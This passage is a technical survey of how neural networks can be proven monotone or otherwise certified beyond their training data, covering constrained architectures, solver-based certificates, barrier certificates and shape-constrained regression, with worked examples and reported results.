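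The first gain looks smaller if the goal is only to pick the best model. The supplement to *Inside-Out* covers 12 shifts between photographs, sketches, cartoons and paintings. On average, the best-performing version of Dependency Depth Bias accounted for 86% of the variance in the models' accuracy on the new style, compared with 77% for their accuracy on the familiar style. But the average rank correlations were 0.90 and 0.88, so accuracy on the familiar style ranked the models nearly as well.

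Both scores require a sample of the new images. *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* (2026) tries to avoid this by reading circuits from the trained weights alone. It proves that a model with perfect accuracy after a shift must have circuits for each class that stay the same across the old and new data and differ from those of other classes. Such circuits don't guarantee perfect accuracy, because a shift can change which answers are right while leaving the circuits intact.

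## How can a model be guaranteed monotone on every input?

Circuits, sparse dictionaries and causal variables come with no proof that they will keep predicting a network's behavior on new kinds of input, so researchers have to keep testing them. Some simpler properties of a model, such as monotonicity, can be proved for every input in a region, whether or not those inputs resemble the training data. If a lender proves that its credit score never falls when an applicant's income rises and the other inputs stay the same, the proof also covers applicants unlike any the lender has seen.

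### One input or several

A function f is monotone in input i if

f(x₁, …, xᵢ, …, x_d) ≤ f(x₁, …, xᵢ′, …, x_d) whenever xᵢ ≤ xᵢ′,

with the other inputs the same on both sides. For a differentiable function, this means that the slope ∂f/∂xᵢ is never negative. If an input should lower the output, as past bankruptcies should lower a credit score, engineers flip its sign and proceed in the same way.

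A function is monotone in several inputs if raising any or all of them, with the rest fixed, never lowers the output. We can raise the inputs one at a time, so it is enough to show that the function is monotone in each of them separately. But each separate check has to cover the whole region. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (Liu, Han et al., 2020) gives an example from a network that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. The score should never fall as any of four counts of past offenses rises. For one defendant, the graph of the score against each count looked monotone. Yet the network gave a higher score to a hypothetical defendant with lower counts and otherwise identical inputs.

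For example, let f(0, 0) = 5, f(1, 0) = 2, f(0, 1) = 2 and f(1, 1) = 4. Both graphs through (1, 1) rise from 2 to 4. The violation is on the two lines from (0, 0), where f falls from 5 to 2, and neither graph shows those lines.

### What a training penalty leaves open

The easiest way to encourage monotonicity is to add a penalty to the training loss, such as the average of

Σᵢ max(0, −∂f/∂xᵢ)²

over a sample of inputs, where the sum runs over the inputs that should be monotone. The penalty is zero when no slope in the sample is negative. Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, point out that engineers usually compute it on the training data, so it enforces monotonicity only there.

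The earlier example f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂ + 5·max(0, x₁ − x₂ − 1) shows the problem. In its training data, x₁ and x₂ run from 0 to 10 and never differ by more than 1. Both slopes are 1 there, so the penalty is zero. But when x₁ exceeds x₂ by more than 1, the slope in x₂ is 1 − 5 = −4.

Liu and colleagues instead compute the penalty on random points from the whole input range. The slope is negative in about 40% of the square from 0 to 10, so some random points would land there almost at once. But with hundreds of inputs, a bad region may be such a small share of the space that no sample lands in it.

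Without such measures, networks can be far from monotone. Sivaraman, Millstein and colleagues (2020), in *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks*, trained an ordinary network to predict heart disease risk, which should rise with blood pressure and cholesterol. For 99% of the test patients, they could move the prediction in the wrong direction by changing those two inputs. Retraining on such counterexamples reduced their number by an average of 62% across several datasets but seldom removed them all.

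### Networks that can't decrease

The oldest way to guarantee monotonicity is to forbid negative weights. *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026) traces this method to work by Archer and Wang in 1993. *Conformal Quantile Regression for Neural Probabilistic Constitutive Modeling* (2026) gives a short proof for networks with one input, and the same argument works for several. Suppose no entry of x exceeds the matching entry of x′. A layer computes σ(Wx + b), where σ is an activation function that never decreases. Because W has no negative entries, no entry of Wx + b exceeds the matching entry of Wx′ + b, and applying σ preserves this order. The next layer therefore also receives ordered inputs, so the order holds through every layer to the output. To keep the weights non-negative during training, engineers can train unrestricted parameters and use their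 squares as the weights.

This proof covers every possible input, but it restricts the network severely. With ReLU activations, the network can only represent convex functions, whose slope never decreases along a straight line. It can't represent diminishing returns. Mikulincer and Reichman (2022), in *Size and depth of monotone neural networks*, give √x on the interval from 0 to 1 as an example. Suppose a convex function N stays within e of √x. Then N(0) is at most e and N(1) is at most 1 + e, so convexity implies

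N(¼) ≤ ¾·e + ¼·(1 + e) = ¼ + e.

But √¼ is ½, so N(¼) must be at least ½ − e. Both bounds can hold only if e is at least ⅛, however large the network is.

Bounded activations such as the sigmoid avoid this limit, but Sartor and colleagues note that they make the whole network bounded, so its output must eventually level off even if the true trend keeps rising. With ReLU, the output can never level off after it has started to rise. The choice of activation therefore determines much of what the model does with out-of-range inputs.

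Mikulincer and Reichman prove that four layers of threshold units, which output 0 or 1, can approximate any continuous monotone function on a box. The size may be a problem. For a function of d inputs with Lipschitz constant L, their construction achieves an error of ε with

(d + 2)·(L√d/ε)^d

neurons. At L = 1 and ε = 0.1, this is 800 neurons for two inputs and about 10¹⁶ for ten. Other constructions may need fewer, but some monotone functions need a number of neurons that grows exponentially with the number of inputs if the weights can't be negative, and only polynomially if they can.

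Sartor and colleagues keep ReLU but avoid the restriction to convex functions by alternating it with its mirror image, min(0, z), which is bounded above by zero instead of below. For instance, 1 + min(0, x − 1) rises until x = 1 and then stays flat, so it is not convex. Networks that alternate the two can approximate any monotone function with four layers. A four-layer ReLU network in which no weight is positive can do the same. It is monotone because each layer reverses the order and an even number of reversals restores it.

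#### Lattices

A lattice stores an output for each vertex of a grid and interpolates between them. With two inputs between 0 and 1, let the stored values be a at (0, 0), b at (1, 0), c at (0, 1) and d at (1, 1). The slope in x₁ is then

(1 − x₂)·(b − a) + x₂·(d − c),

which is a weighted average of the changes along the two horizontal edges. It is non-negative throughout the square exactly when b ≥ a and d ≥ c. Engineers therefore only need to keep neighboring vertex values in the right order during training, which is a finite list of inequalities.

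The guarantee covers inputs inside the grid. If the program moves each input that falls outside the grid to the nearest edge, the function stays monotone but is flat beyond that edge. A single lattice with 20 inputs needs at least 2²⁰ vertices, over a million, so deep lattice networks combine many small lattices. Sivaraman and colleagues call lattices "structurally rigid". When Liu and colleagues tested models that predict how many comments blog posts will receive, a deep lattice network used more parameters than their own certified network (27,903 against 8,492) and had a slightly larger error (0.161 against 0.158).

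#### A limited slope plus a straight line

Kitouni, Nolte and Williams (2021), in *Robust and Provably Monotonic Networks*, allow negative weights but limit how steep the network can be. They build a network g whose slope in every input lies between −λ and λ, then add λ times each input that should be monotone:

f(x) = g(x) + λ·Σ_{i∈S} xᵢ.

If xᵢ rises by t, g can fall by at most λt, while the added term rises by exactly λt. The output therefore can't fall, and this holds for all real inputs. Rescaling the weights during training limits the slope of g by keeping the product of the layers' largest column sums of absolute weights at or below λ.

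The slope of f in each chosen input lies between 0 and 2λ, so the model cannot fit a steeper function. In the two-input example, the slope in x₁ reaches 6, so λ would have to be at least 3. The engineers have to choose λ before they know how steep the right function is, and a very large λ removes most of the protection against sudden jumps.

The limit must also apply to each input separately. If λ instead limited the total length of g's gradient, f would still be monotone, but it could not be flat in two chosen inputs at once. That would require g to have a slope of −λ in both, giving a gradient of length λ√2. Flat regions also require an activation function that lets g reach its full permitted slope, so that g can cancel the added line. ReLU tends to lose slope from layer to layer, so Kitouni and colleagues use an activation that sorts values within small groups. Nolte, Kitouni and Williams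 (2023) explain in *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks* that, with this activation, the construction can approximate every monotone function that respects the slope limit.

### Certifying a network after training

Engineers can also train an ordinary network and then try to prove that it is monotone. This method does not restrict the functions the network can represent, but the proof covers only a bounded region of inputs and may take a long time to compute.

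Liu and colleagues do this for ReLU networks. A two-layer network has the form f(x) = Σₖ aₖ·max(0, wₖ·x + bₖ), and its slope in input i is

∂f/∂xᵢ = Σₖ zₖ·aₖ·wₖᵢ,

where zₖ is 1 if unit k is active and 0 if it is not. The task is to find the smallest slope anywhere in a box. If lₖ and uₖ are the lowest and highest values that wₖ·x + bₖ can take in the box, two linear conditions tie each switch to the input:

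lₖ·(1 − zₖ) ≤ wₖ·x + bₖ ≤ uₖ·zₖ.

This is a mixed-integer linear program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers and all the conditions are linear. Standard software can solve it. If the smallest slope is at least zero, the network is monotone throughout the box.

In the two-input example, the slope in x₂ is 1 − 5z, where z is 1 when x₁ − x₂ − 1 is positive and 0 otherwise. When both inputs range from 0 to 10, the smallest slope is −4, so the certificate fails. If the box is limited to x₁ ≤ 0.5, the unit never switches on, the smallest slope is 1, and the certificate succeeds. This certificate does not guarantee monotonicity on the larger box. Someone who expects patients aged 105 should therefore extend the box to that age before running the solver, even if the training data stop at 90.

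A hundred units have 2¹⁰⁰ on/off patterns, but the solver rules out large groups of them together and can stop once it has shown that the minimum isn't negative. Liu and colleagues report that the solver took less than four seconds with 100 neurons in the first layer, on a machine with 48 cores. They consider an exact solution impractical with around 1,000 on/off switches. For deeper networks, they certify each pair of layers separately, which can reject a network that is monotone as a whole. They train with a penalty on every pair, and if the network fails, they multiply the penalty's weight by ten and train again until it passes. Unlike a network restricted to non-negative weights, the resulting networks can have paths from a monotone input to the output whose weights have a negative product. One network had 42,972 such paths out of 100,000.

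Sivaraman and colleagues correct a network's predictions without changing the network. Suppose a network gives houses with one to five rooms the values 3, 6, 5, 4 and 8. The upper envelope replaces each output with the highest output for that many rooms or fewer, which gives 3, 6, 6, 6 and 8. The lower envelope uses the lowest output for that many rooms or more, which gives 3, 4, 4, 4 and 8. Either envelope makes the predictions monotone. When several inputs should be monotone, the search for the highest or lowest output must vary them together, because taking the worst case for each input alone can leave violations of monotonicity.

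For each prediction, a solver searches a bounded box for the input that most violates monotonicity relative to the case at hand, so the method doesn't have to compute the whole envelope. Each search took a few seconds on car fuel-consumption data, for a network with three layers of 12 neurons. Searching for the worst pair of inputs anywhere in the box took 48.29 minutes for a single feature. The networks for the other datasets had 16 neurons per layer, and the time grows with the size of the network. Accuracy hardly changed. With three monotone inputs, the mean squared error on the car data went from 9.33 to 9.63. The guarantee requires running the solver with the network, so it is lost if someone runs the network alone to save time.

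Neither method handles smooth activations such as tanh directly. Polo-Molina, Alfaya and Portela (2024), in *A Mathematical Certification for Positivity Conditions in Neural Networks*, handle these with an algorithm called LipVor. It uses an upper bound L on how fast the slope can change, which they compute from the weights. If the slope at a point is 0.6 and L is 2, the slope must stay positive inside a ball of radius 0.6/2 = 0.3 around that point. The algorithm adds points until the balls cover the whole region or it finds a point where the slope is too low. A network that is flat anywhere can't be certified, because a slope of zero gives a ball of radius zero.

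Their test networks were tiny. One had ten hidden neurons and predicted the temperature of a heated rod from position and time, within bounded ranges. It failed at first, then passed in 581 iterations after retraining on the counterexamples. The other had two layers of five neurons and rated job candidates on four scores, each rescaled to between 0 and 1. It passed in 423 iterations. Polo-Molina and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the number of iterations, which grows exponentially with the number of inputs. With L = 0.91, as in the second network, and a required slope of 0.1, the limit is about 34,000 for four inputs and 5 × 10²⁷ for twenty. The actual number may be far smaller, as it was here, but I don't expect this method to scale to models with hundreds of inputs.

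### What two known outputs imply

Suppose a model is monotone in both of its inputs, with f(2, 3) = 10 and f(4, 5) = 16. Every input between these two points, such as (3, 4), has an output between 10 and 16. An input above (4, 5), such as (9, 9), has an output of at least 16, but monotonicity sets no upper limit on it. An input below (2, 3) has an output of at most 10.

We learn nothing about (5, 1). Its first value is higher than in both known points and its second value is lower, so we can't reach it from either point by only raising or only lowering inputs. The proof shows the direction of each input's effect but not its size, and the answer at (5, 1) depends on which of two opposing effects is larger.

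The construction by Kitouni and colleagues does better because it also limits the slopes. With λ = 1, each slope lies between 0 and 2. Going from (4, 5) to (5, 1) adds at most 2 for the first input and subtracts at most 8 for the second, so the output lies between 8 and 18. The same calculation from (2, 3) gives 6 to 16. The output must lie in both ranges, so f(5, 1) is between 8 and 16.

Comparable pairs of cases, in which one case is at least as high as the other in every input, become rare as the number of inputs grows. If two cases have independent random values for d inputs, the chance that they are comparable is 2/2^d, which is one half for two inputs and 1 in 512 for ten. The chance is higher when the inputs are correlated. But if the model is monotone in only some of its inputs, the two cases must match exactly on all the others. A user who has only a table of past outputs may therefore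 get few useful bounds from monotonicity, while a user who can run the model can choose which cases to compare.

### Two corners of a box

If each input varies between fixed limits, the possible inputs form a box. A model that is monotonically increasing in every input has its lowest output on the box when all the inputs are at their lowest, and its highest when they are all at their highest. Running the model at these two corners therefore gives the exact range of its output over the whole box, even with 20 inputs, when the box has over a million corners. For an ordinary network, finding this range is a hard optimization problem.

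The two corners also limit how far a monotone explanation can be from the model. If the model f ranges from 10 to 16 on a box and the explanation g ranges from 11 to 15, they differ by at most the larger of 16 − 11 and 15 − 10, which is 5. This limit holds everywhere in the box, with or without training data there. Dividing the box into smaller ones tightens the limit, but halving every side of a 20-dimensional box produces over a million pieces.

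In *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026) use the corner argument to prove that large systems stay safe. They consider a system that moves from state x to state F(x) at each step, such as a road network in which x lists the traffic density on every stretch. They don't know F, but they can query a simulator. They assume that F is monotone, so that denser traffic now never means lighter traffic later. The unsafe states must also be closed upward, meaning that raising any value in an unsafe state leaves it unsafe.

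The proof uses a barrier certificate, a function B that is low on the starting states and high on the unsafe ones. If B can never climb from at most some level δ to above it in one step, the system can never reach an unsafe state. Alavi and colleagues prove that whenever such a system is safe, a monotone B exists. They can then check a whole box of states at its lowest corner, x_low, and its highest, x_high:

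if B(x_low) ≤ δ, then B(F(x_high)) ≤ δ.

To see why this is enough, take any state x in the box with B(x) ≤ δ. Since B is monotone, B(x_low) ≤ δ too, so the check ensures that B(F(x_high)) ≤ δ. Since F is also monotone, F(x) is no higher than F(x_high), so B(F(x)) ≤ δ.

For example, suppose the density of a single stretch of road lies between 0 and 50 and follows F(x) = 0.5x + 10. It starts at 5 or less and is unsafe at 40 or more. With B(x) = x and δ = 30, the boxes from 0 to 30 and from 30 to 40 both pass, because F(30) = 25 and F(40) = 30. The box from 40 to 50 needs no check because its lowest corner is already above δ. Two queries therefore prove that the density never exceeds 30.

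In realistic cases, a neural network has to learn B. The researchers designed a monotone architecture for this, which takes the largest of several non-negatively weighted sums of the inputs, passes it through a small monotone network, and takes the smallest result over several such branches. Training stops when every corner check holds exactly, at which point B is a valid proof. If training never gets there, the method gives no answer. Some of the results, averaged over ten runs, are:

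| System | States | Simulator queries | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillators on a power-grid layout | 13,659 | 13,666 | 787.1 |
| Freeway traffic | 1,000 | 151,001 | 542.2 |
| Population dynamics | 2,000 | 2,301 | 62.3 |
| Ribosome flow | 1,000 | 16,001 | 14,112.5 |

Two earlier methods that don't use monotonicity solved none of these. One failed to converge within 12 hours, and the other ran out of memory because the number of samples it needs grows exponentially with the number of states. The new architecture also mattered, since a network with non-negative weights and an older monotone design both failed to produce a certificate within 12 hours on the traffic and population systems.

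The number of queries grows linearly with the number of states if the number of boxes stays fixed, which isn't always possible. A traffic example with only two states required 103,000 boxes when the check looked one step ahead. The 1,000-state network was instead tested with a version of the check that looks up to 50,000 steps ahead.

B is monotone by construction, but the proof also requires F to be monotone. The researchers assume this from physical laws or other knowledge of the system, and the method doesn't verify it. If lighter traffic on one road could ever cause a jam on another, the corner checks might all pass and the system could still become unsafe.

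### True of the model, even if false of the world

"Raising this input never lowers the output" is also an explanation, though it predicts the direction of a change rather than the output itself. A proof that it holds throughout a region guarantees a zero error rate on all pairs of points there that differ only in that input. The explanation therefore survives any distribution shift within the region, regardless of the density ratio or the support of the training distribution. Only a change to the model, such as retraining it without the constraint, can invalidate it.

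A monotonicity guarantee for one input assumes that the other inputs stay fixed. For the loan data that Liu and colleagues used, the predicted risk of default must not rise as income or time in the current job increases. An applicant who has just moved to a better-paid job has a higher income but less time in the job, so the guarantees don't determine whether the predicted risk rises or falls. Kitouni and colleagues warn of an extreme case in which x₂ always equals −x₁ in the training data. The data then contain no example of one input rising while the other stays fixed, which is the change the guarantee covers.

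The proof also does not show that the world behaves like the model. Sivaraman and colleagues caution that their method can impose monotonicity on features that should not have it. For example, a model could be proven never to predict less benefit from a larger dose of a drug, even a lethal dose. An explanation stating this would be faithful to the model, even though the prediction would be disastrously wrong. Even when the constraint is correct, whether it makes predictions more accurate beyond the data has to be tested separately.

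Sometimes engineers want a constraint that their training data contradict. The LHCb experiment at the Large Hadron Collider has to decide within moments which particle collisions to record. Kitouni and colleagues trained a network on simulated collisions to recognize particles that travel a short distance before they decay. Most simulated candidates at very large distances were false alarms, so an unconstrained network learned to reject them. But an unknown long-lived particle would look much the same, and the physicists did not want to discard it. They therefore constrained the network so that a more distant decay always scores at least as high as a nearer one that is otherwise identical. With this constraint, they lost a few percent of the ordinary decays they could otherwise have kept. LHCb adopted the monotone network as its main selection algorithm for the run that began in 2022.

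## Do shape constraints improve predictions beyond the data?

A model proved monotone can still be badly wrong. For example, a credit score that never falls as income rises may be 200 points too high for everyone. Engineers impose monotonicity and other shape constraints, such as limits on a function's curvature or range, partly because they expect more accurate predictions where data are scarce. A simple argument supports this expectation at the data points, but the argument is weaker beyond them, and the experimental results there are mixed.

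### Moving a fit to the nearest monotone function

Suppose the true function f* is monotone, but noise in the data has led to a fit f̂ that isn't. To get the squared distance between two functions, written ‖·‖², add up their squared differences at the data points. If p is the monotone function closest to f̂, then

‖p − f*‖² ≤ ‖f̂ − f*‖² − ‖f̂ − p‖².

Projecting f̂ onto the monotone functions, which gives p, therefore never moves the fit farther from the truth. It reduces the squared distance to the truth by at least the squared distance between f̂ and p.

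The inequality above holds because the angle at p between the directions to f̂ and f* is at least 90°. A weighted average of two monotone functions is also monotone, so every function on the straight line from p to f* is monotone, and none of them can be closer to f̂ than p is. If the angle were less than 90°, a small step from p toward f* would bring us closer to f̂. In a triangle with such an angle at p, the squared distance from f̂ to f* is at least the sum of the squared distances from p to f̂ and from p to f*.

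For example, suppose the true response to a drug is 10 at every dose, which counts as monotone. A line fitted to noisy data gives 13, 12 and 11 at doses 1, 2 and 3. The closest line that doesn't fall is flat at 12, and the squared distance from the truth drops from 9 + 4 + 1 = 14 to 4 + 4 + 4 = 12. At dose 4, however, the original line gives 10, which is right, while the flat line is off by 2. The inequality covers only the doses with data, so it doesn't apply to dose 4.

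Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Conformalized Rate-Adaptive Sensing*, carry the argument beyond the data at a price. They want to decide when a scanner has taken enough measurements to reconstruct an image. After the first few steps, their method has to predict how much the later ones will add. It fits a polynomial to the logarithm of the amount each step has added so far, with the constraint that the curve never rises. If the true curve is a polynomial of at most the chosen degree and also never rises, the squared error over the later steps is at most

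C·(‖f̂ − f*‖² − ‖f̂ − p‖²),

compared with C·‖f̂ − f*‖² for the unconstrained fit. C is the largest factor by which the sum of squares of such a polynomial over the later steps can exceed its sum of squares over the observed ones.

For straight lines observed at doses 1, 2 and 3, C is 7/3 at dose 4 and about 32 at dose 10. In the example, projection lowers the bound on the squared error at dose 4 from about 32.7 to 28, but the actual squared error rises from 0 to 4. Yang and Zhang acknowledge that a tighter bound doesn't guarantee a smaller error in every dataset. Their experiments compare rules for stopping the scan and don't isolate the effect of the constraint.

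### A constraint that holds only where there are data

The projection argument also holds only if the true response is monotone. Suppose the true response equals the dose up to 5 and 10 minus the dose after that. A monotone model trained on doses up to 5 can fit its data perfectly, but if it outputs 5 at dose 5, it must output at least 5 at every higher dose. The true response is 2 at dose 8 and 0 at dose 10, so the model is off by at least 3 and 5 at those doses, respectively.

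An unconstrained model might also fail to predict the fall, but the monotone model certainly will. More data on doses up to 5 wouldn't help, because all the data in that range fit the constraint.

Even when the constraint is true, it sets no upper limit on the prediction at dose 8, so the fitting method's extrapolation rule still determines how much the prediction rises.

### Checking a formula with interval arithmetic

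Some of the most direct tests of extrapolation come from symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data. A common search method, genetic programming, starts with random formulas, favors those with smaller errors, and recombines and alters them over many generations. To impose a shape constraint, the program has to check a very large number of formulas, so each check must take little computation.

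*Shape-constrained Symbolic Regression* (Kronberger, de Franca and colleagues, 2021) uses interval arithmetic, which calculates a formula's output range from the ranges of its inputs. If x runs from 1 to 3, then x² runs from 1 to 9. To check that a formula never decreases in x, the program computes the range of its derivative with respect to x and accepts the formula if the lower end is at least zero. The input ranges come from prior knowledge, so they can extend past the training data.

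The computed range always contains the true one but may be too wide, because the method treats each appearance of x as if it could vary separately. For x − x, it gives −2 to 2 instead of 0. The same problem can make the program reject a valid formula. The derivative of x³/3 − x²/2 is x² − x, which interval arithmetic puts between 1 − 3 = −2 and 9 − 1 = 8, so the program rejects the formula. If we write the same derivative as x(x − 1), the range is 0 to 6 and the formula passes.

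This kind of check is pessimistic, meaning that any formula it accepts is valid, but it may reject valid formulas too. An optimistic check computes the derivative at a finite number of points. *Shape-constrained Symbolic Regression with NSGA-III* (2022) explains that any formula an optimistic check rejects is invalid, but it can accept invalid formulas too. For example, the derivative (x − 1.5)² − 0.1 is positive at x = 1, 2 and 3 but negative at x = 1.5.

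### Tests inside and outside the training range

Kronberger and colleagues tested shape constraints on 19 known formulas, each with and without slight noise, and on four real datasets. The constraints usually worsened predictions on new cases from the training range. Plain genetic programming had a smaller error without them in 27 of the 42 comparisons, and a version that also fine-tuned the numbers in each formula had a smaller error without them in 32.

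The researchers judged extrapolation only from graphs. Unconstrained formulas for the friction of industrial plates often gave extreme values outside the training range. The constrained formulas gave more sensible values there, but some fit poorly or were even constant.

Later that year, in *Using Shape Constraints for Improving Symbolic Regression Models*, Haider, de Franca and colleagues (2021) also measured errors outside the range. They used 13 physics formulas for the in-range tests and added three more for the out-of-range tests, which held out cases near the edges of the input space. The constraints also covered those edges. The noise variance was 0%, 10%, 30% or 100% of the variance of the true outputs, and they ran each genetic search 30 times.

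The table counts the problems on which the best constrained method had a smaller, equal or larger median error than the best unconstrained one.

| Noise | In range: smaller / equal / larger | Out of range: smaller / equal / larger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 / 6 / 5 | 0 / 4 / 12 |
| 10% | 12 / 0 / 1 | 7 / 0 / 9 |
| 30% | 9 / 0 / 4 | 5 / 1 / 10 |
| 100% | 10 / 0 / 3 | 10 / 0 / 6 |

The constraints helped more when the data were noisy, but less often outside the range than inside it. The counts are also biased toward the constrained methods, because they compare the best of five constrained methods with the best of three unconstrained ones. Even inside the range, Haider and colleagues found no significant advantage over the best unconstrained methods. They state in their abstract that constraints improve extrapolation, but conclude that they found no convincing evidence of a general benefit.

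The results varied enormously between problems. These are median out-of-range errors for plain genetic programming at 30% noise, as a percentage of the variance in the outputs, so that always guessing the average of the test outputs would score 100:

| Problem | Without constraints | With constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Pagie | 377 | 9 |
| Kotanchek | 96 | 288 |
| UnwrappedBall | 386 | 724 |

The constraints were true in all three problems, so false constraints can't explain the two bad results. On Kotanchek with 10% noise, all four constrained genetic searches had the same median error, 265.25. They probably all returned a constant function, which satisfies any monotonicity constraint. A pessimistic check makes this outcome more likely because it can reject better formulas during the search.

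The polynomial results support this explanation. Haider and colleagues also fitted polynomials with and without constraints, and they enforced the constraints without interval arithmetic. On Kotanchek with 10% noise, the constraints reduced the polynomial's error from 92 to 14. Across all problems and noise levels, the reported median out-of-range error was smaller with constraints in 41 of 64 comparisons and larger in 13. The median in-range error was smaller in 24 of 52 and larger in 18.

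For polynomials, constraints helped more with extrapolation than with interpolation, but unconstrained polynomials leave a lot of room for improvement. On Pagie without noise, constraints reduced the error from 462 million to 64.

### What a constraint can cost

Constraints can also make a model less accurate on familiar data, and Kriuk (2026), in *The Cost of a Physics Prior Is Bounded by the Ablation Gap*, proves a simple limit on this cost. A model that ignores an input is monotone in it, because changing the input never changes the output. The models that satisfy the constraint therefore include every model that ignores the constrained inputs. It follows that

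0 ≤ cost of the constraint ≤ loss from dropping the constrained inputs,

where each term compares the best models of its kind. Trained models can break the inequality slightly, because training rarely finds the best one.

Kriuk tested this on 26,681 records of fires in Eurasia, which a model had to sort into three levels of severity. The constraints required predicted severity never to fall with temperature or wind and never to rise with humidity or rain. The scores below are macro-F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and gives each level equal weight:

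| Other inputs available | Unconstrained | Constrained | Weather dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latitude and longitude | 0.832 | 0.782 | 0.703 |
| None | 0.736 | 0.384 | 0.313 |

The same constraints reduced performance by 0.05 when the model also had coordinates and by 0.35 when it didn't. With coordinates, the model could largely do without the weather data, so no constraint on the weather could reduce performance much. A small reduction is therefore poor evidence that a constraint is true. Without coordinates, the constraints removed 83% of the improvement that the weather data provided, which suggests that the textbook directions of the weather effects fit the recorded fires badly.

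Kriuk points out that the limit doesn't cover extrapolation. In the dose example, the constraint adds no error on doses up to 5 but forces an error of at least 3 at dose 8. The fire model's substitute for the weather could also fail in a new region, because what the model learned about one set of coordinates may not apply to another. In the test closest to this situation, Kriuk held out whole 10° by 10° blocks of land. The constrained model scored 0.020 higher than the unconstrained one, but Kriuk estimates that these experiments can't detect differences below 0.022.

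### Correcting a model that contradicts doctors

Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025), in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, studied 85,432 men treated for prostate cancer. They trained boosted trees to predict whether a patient would survive for ten years. They used a survey of five clinicians and further discussion with a clinical collaborator to identify nine features that should never raise predicted survival as they increase. These include age, tumor stage and PSA, a protein measured in the blood.

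The unconstrained model violated these expectations even with 68,345 training patients. Its average predicted survival went up and down as tumor stage or PSA rose, both in ranges with few patients and in ranges with many. Adding the constraints removed the violations and left the AUC-ROC at 0.77. The constraints improved accuracy only when the researchers trained on 100 or 200 patients. With 300 or more, the two models performed about equally well.

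When Vallon and colleagues reversed all nine constraints, accuracy fell at every training size, so the data did contain evidence about the right directions. However, the test patients were a random fifth of the same dataset. The study therefore shows that correcting the model did not reduce accuracy for patients like those in the training data, but it can't show whether the corrected model predicts better for patients who differ from them. Testing both models on such patients would be worthwhile, because the two models' predictions still differed when the training sets were large.

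Clinicians didn't prefer the constrained model either. Six of them compared SHAP charts from pairs of models trained on 400 patients and chose the constrained one for 47.7% of 216 patients. They chose it more often when the two charts differed more. A SHAP chart explains one prediction for one patient, so it can't directly show that predicted survival would rise if the same patient had a more advanced tumor.

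### When to expect a gain

A constraint should improve predictions beyond the data when it is true there, the data near the new inputs are sparse or noisy, and the unconstrained fit would violate it. If the fit is already monotone, projection leaves it unchanged. With clean data, a constraint can increase error. On Pagie without noise, genetic programming with fine-tuning found the exact formula in all 30 runs, and adding the constraints raised its median error from 0 to 1.06.

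Before imposing a constraint, engineers can check whether the unconstrained model violates it by running the model on the new inputs and varying one feature at a time. To find out whether the constraint is true for those inputs, they need evidence from outside the training data, such as a physical law or a trial at higher doses.

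## Which other properties can be certified away from the data?

Researchers can prove several properties, including monotonicity, for a region where they have no data. Some of the others limit how much an explanation can differ from the model. Each proof relies on the form of the model, a computer search of the region, or an assumed limit on the distribution shift.

| Basis | Guarantee | What it concerns |
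|---|---|---|
| Form: additivity | Outputs for enough familiar combinations determine the outputs for new ones | The model, and the gap to an explanation that is also additive |
| Form: convexity | The output lies on or below the straight line between two known points, and on or above that line beyond them | The model |
| Form: bounded output | The output never leaves a fixed range, such as 0 to 1 | The model, and the gap to an explanation with the same range |
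| Form: Lipschitz constant | The output changes by at most a fixed amount per unit of distance | The model, and the gap to an explanation that has its own constant |
| A verifier run over a region | Any property that the verifier can express and prove | The model alone, or the model and the explanation together |
| An assumed limit on the density ratio | The infidelity grows by at most that factor | The explanation, given an assumption about the world |

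Guarantees that come from a model's form apply to the world only if we assume the world has the same form. They also differ in how much they rule out. Suppose a convex model outputs 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1. The line through these points reaches 3 at x = 3, so the model must output at least 3 there, but convexity sets no upper limit. A bounded output has both upper and lower limits at every input, but they may be too wide to be useful. For example, if a model and its explanation both return probabilities, the bounds guarantee only that they differ by at most 1.

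### From a few points to an interval

Lipschitz constants make it possible to certify an explanation with a finite number of checks. Suppose a network f has one input and a Lipschitz constant of 2, and a simpler surrogate g has a constant of 1. When the input moves by one unit, f changes by at most 2 and g by at most 1, so the gap between them changes by at most 3.

An engineer runs both at points 0.2 apart, from 0 to 10, and finds that they never differ by more than 0.1. Every input between two points lies within 0.1 of one of them, so the gap there is at most

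0.1 + 3 × 0.1 = 0.4.

These 51 checks therefore cover infinitely many inputs, and the argument does not rely on the training distribution. One unit past the last point, the limit is 0.1 + 3 × 1 = 3.1. More checks between 0 and 10 would barely lower this figure, but the engineer can run both functions at points beyond 10, even if there are no data there.

The certificate is only as good as its constants. Engineers often calculate a network's constant by multiplying limits for its separate layers, which can make it far too large. If this method gave 200 for f instead of 2, the limit between neighboring points would be 0.1 + 201 × 0.1 = 20.2.

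A model with many inputs needs too many points to check. Ten values for each of 20 inputs make 10²⁰ combinations, which would take more than 3,000 years to check at a billion per second. Even with that many points, if every input runs from 0 to 1, the center of a grid cell is about 0.25 from the nearest point, because small distances in 20 directions combine. With the same constants, the gap there could still be 0.85.

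Knowing the form of both functions can greatly reduce the number of inputs that need checking. If f and g are both additive and agree exactly on one baseline and on the 180 inputs that differ from it in a single value, they agree on all 10²⁰ combinations.

*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) proves a similar result for text. If two transformers with fixed-precision arithmetic agree on every string up to a certain length, they agree on strings of every length. The proof treats the pair as a machine that reads a string symbol by symbol and can change state only a limited number of times, so if any string makes the two disagree, some short string does too. This would cover a shift to longer inputs if the explanation were itself a transformer. But any such length limit must grow at least in proportion to the number of values the arithmetic can represent, which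 is up to 65,536 for 16-bit numbers. Checking every string quickly becomes impractical as the limit grows, since even with only two symbols there are more than a million strings of length 20.

### Letting a program search the region

A neural network verifier takes a network, a region of inputs and a description of an unwanted output. If it finishes in time, it either proves that no input in the region produces such an output or finds one that does. Most verifiers use interval arithmetic or a tighter method to calculate a range that must contain every output for the region. If the range is too wide to rule out the unwanted output, they split the region, or treat a ReLU's "on" and "off" states as separate cases, and recalculate the range for each case.

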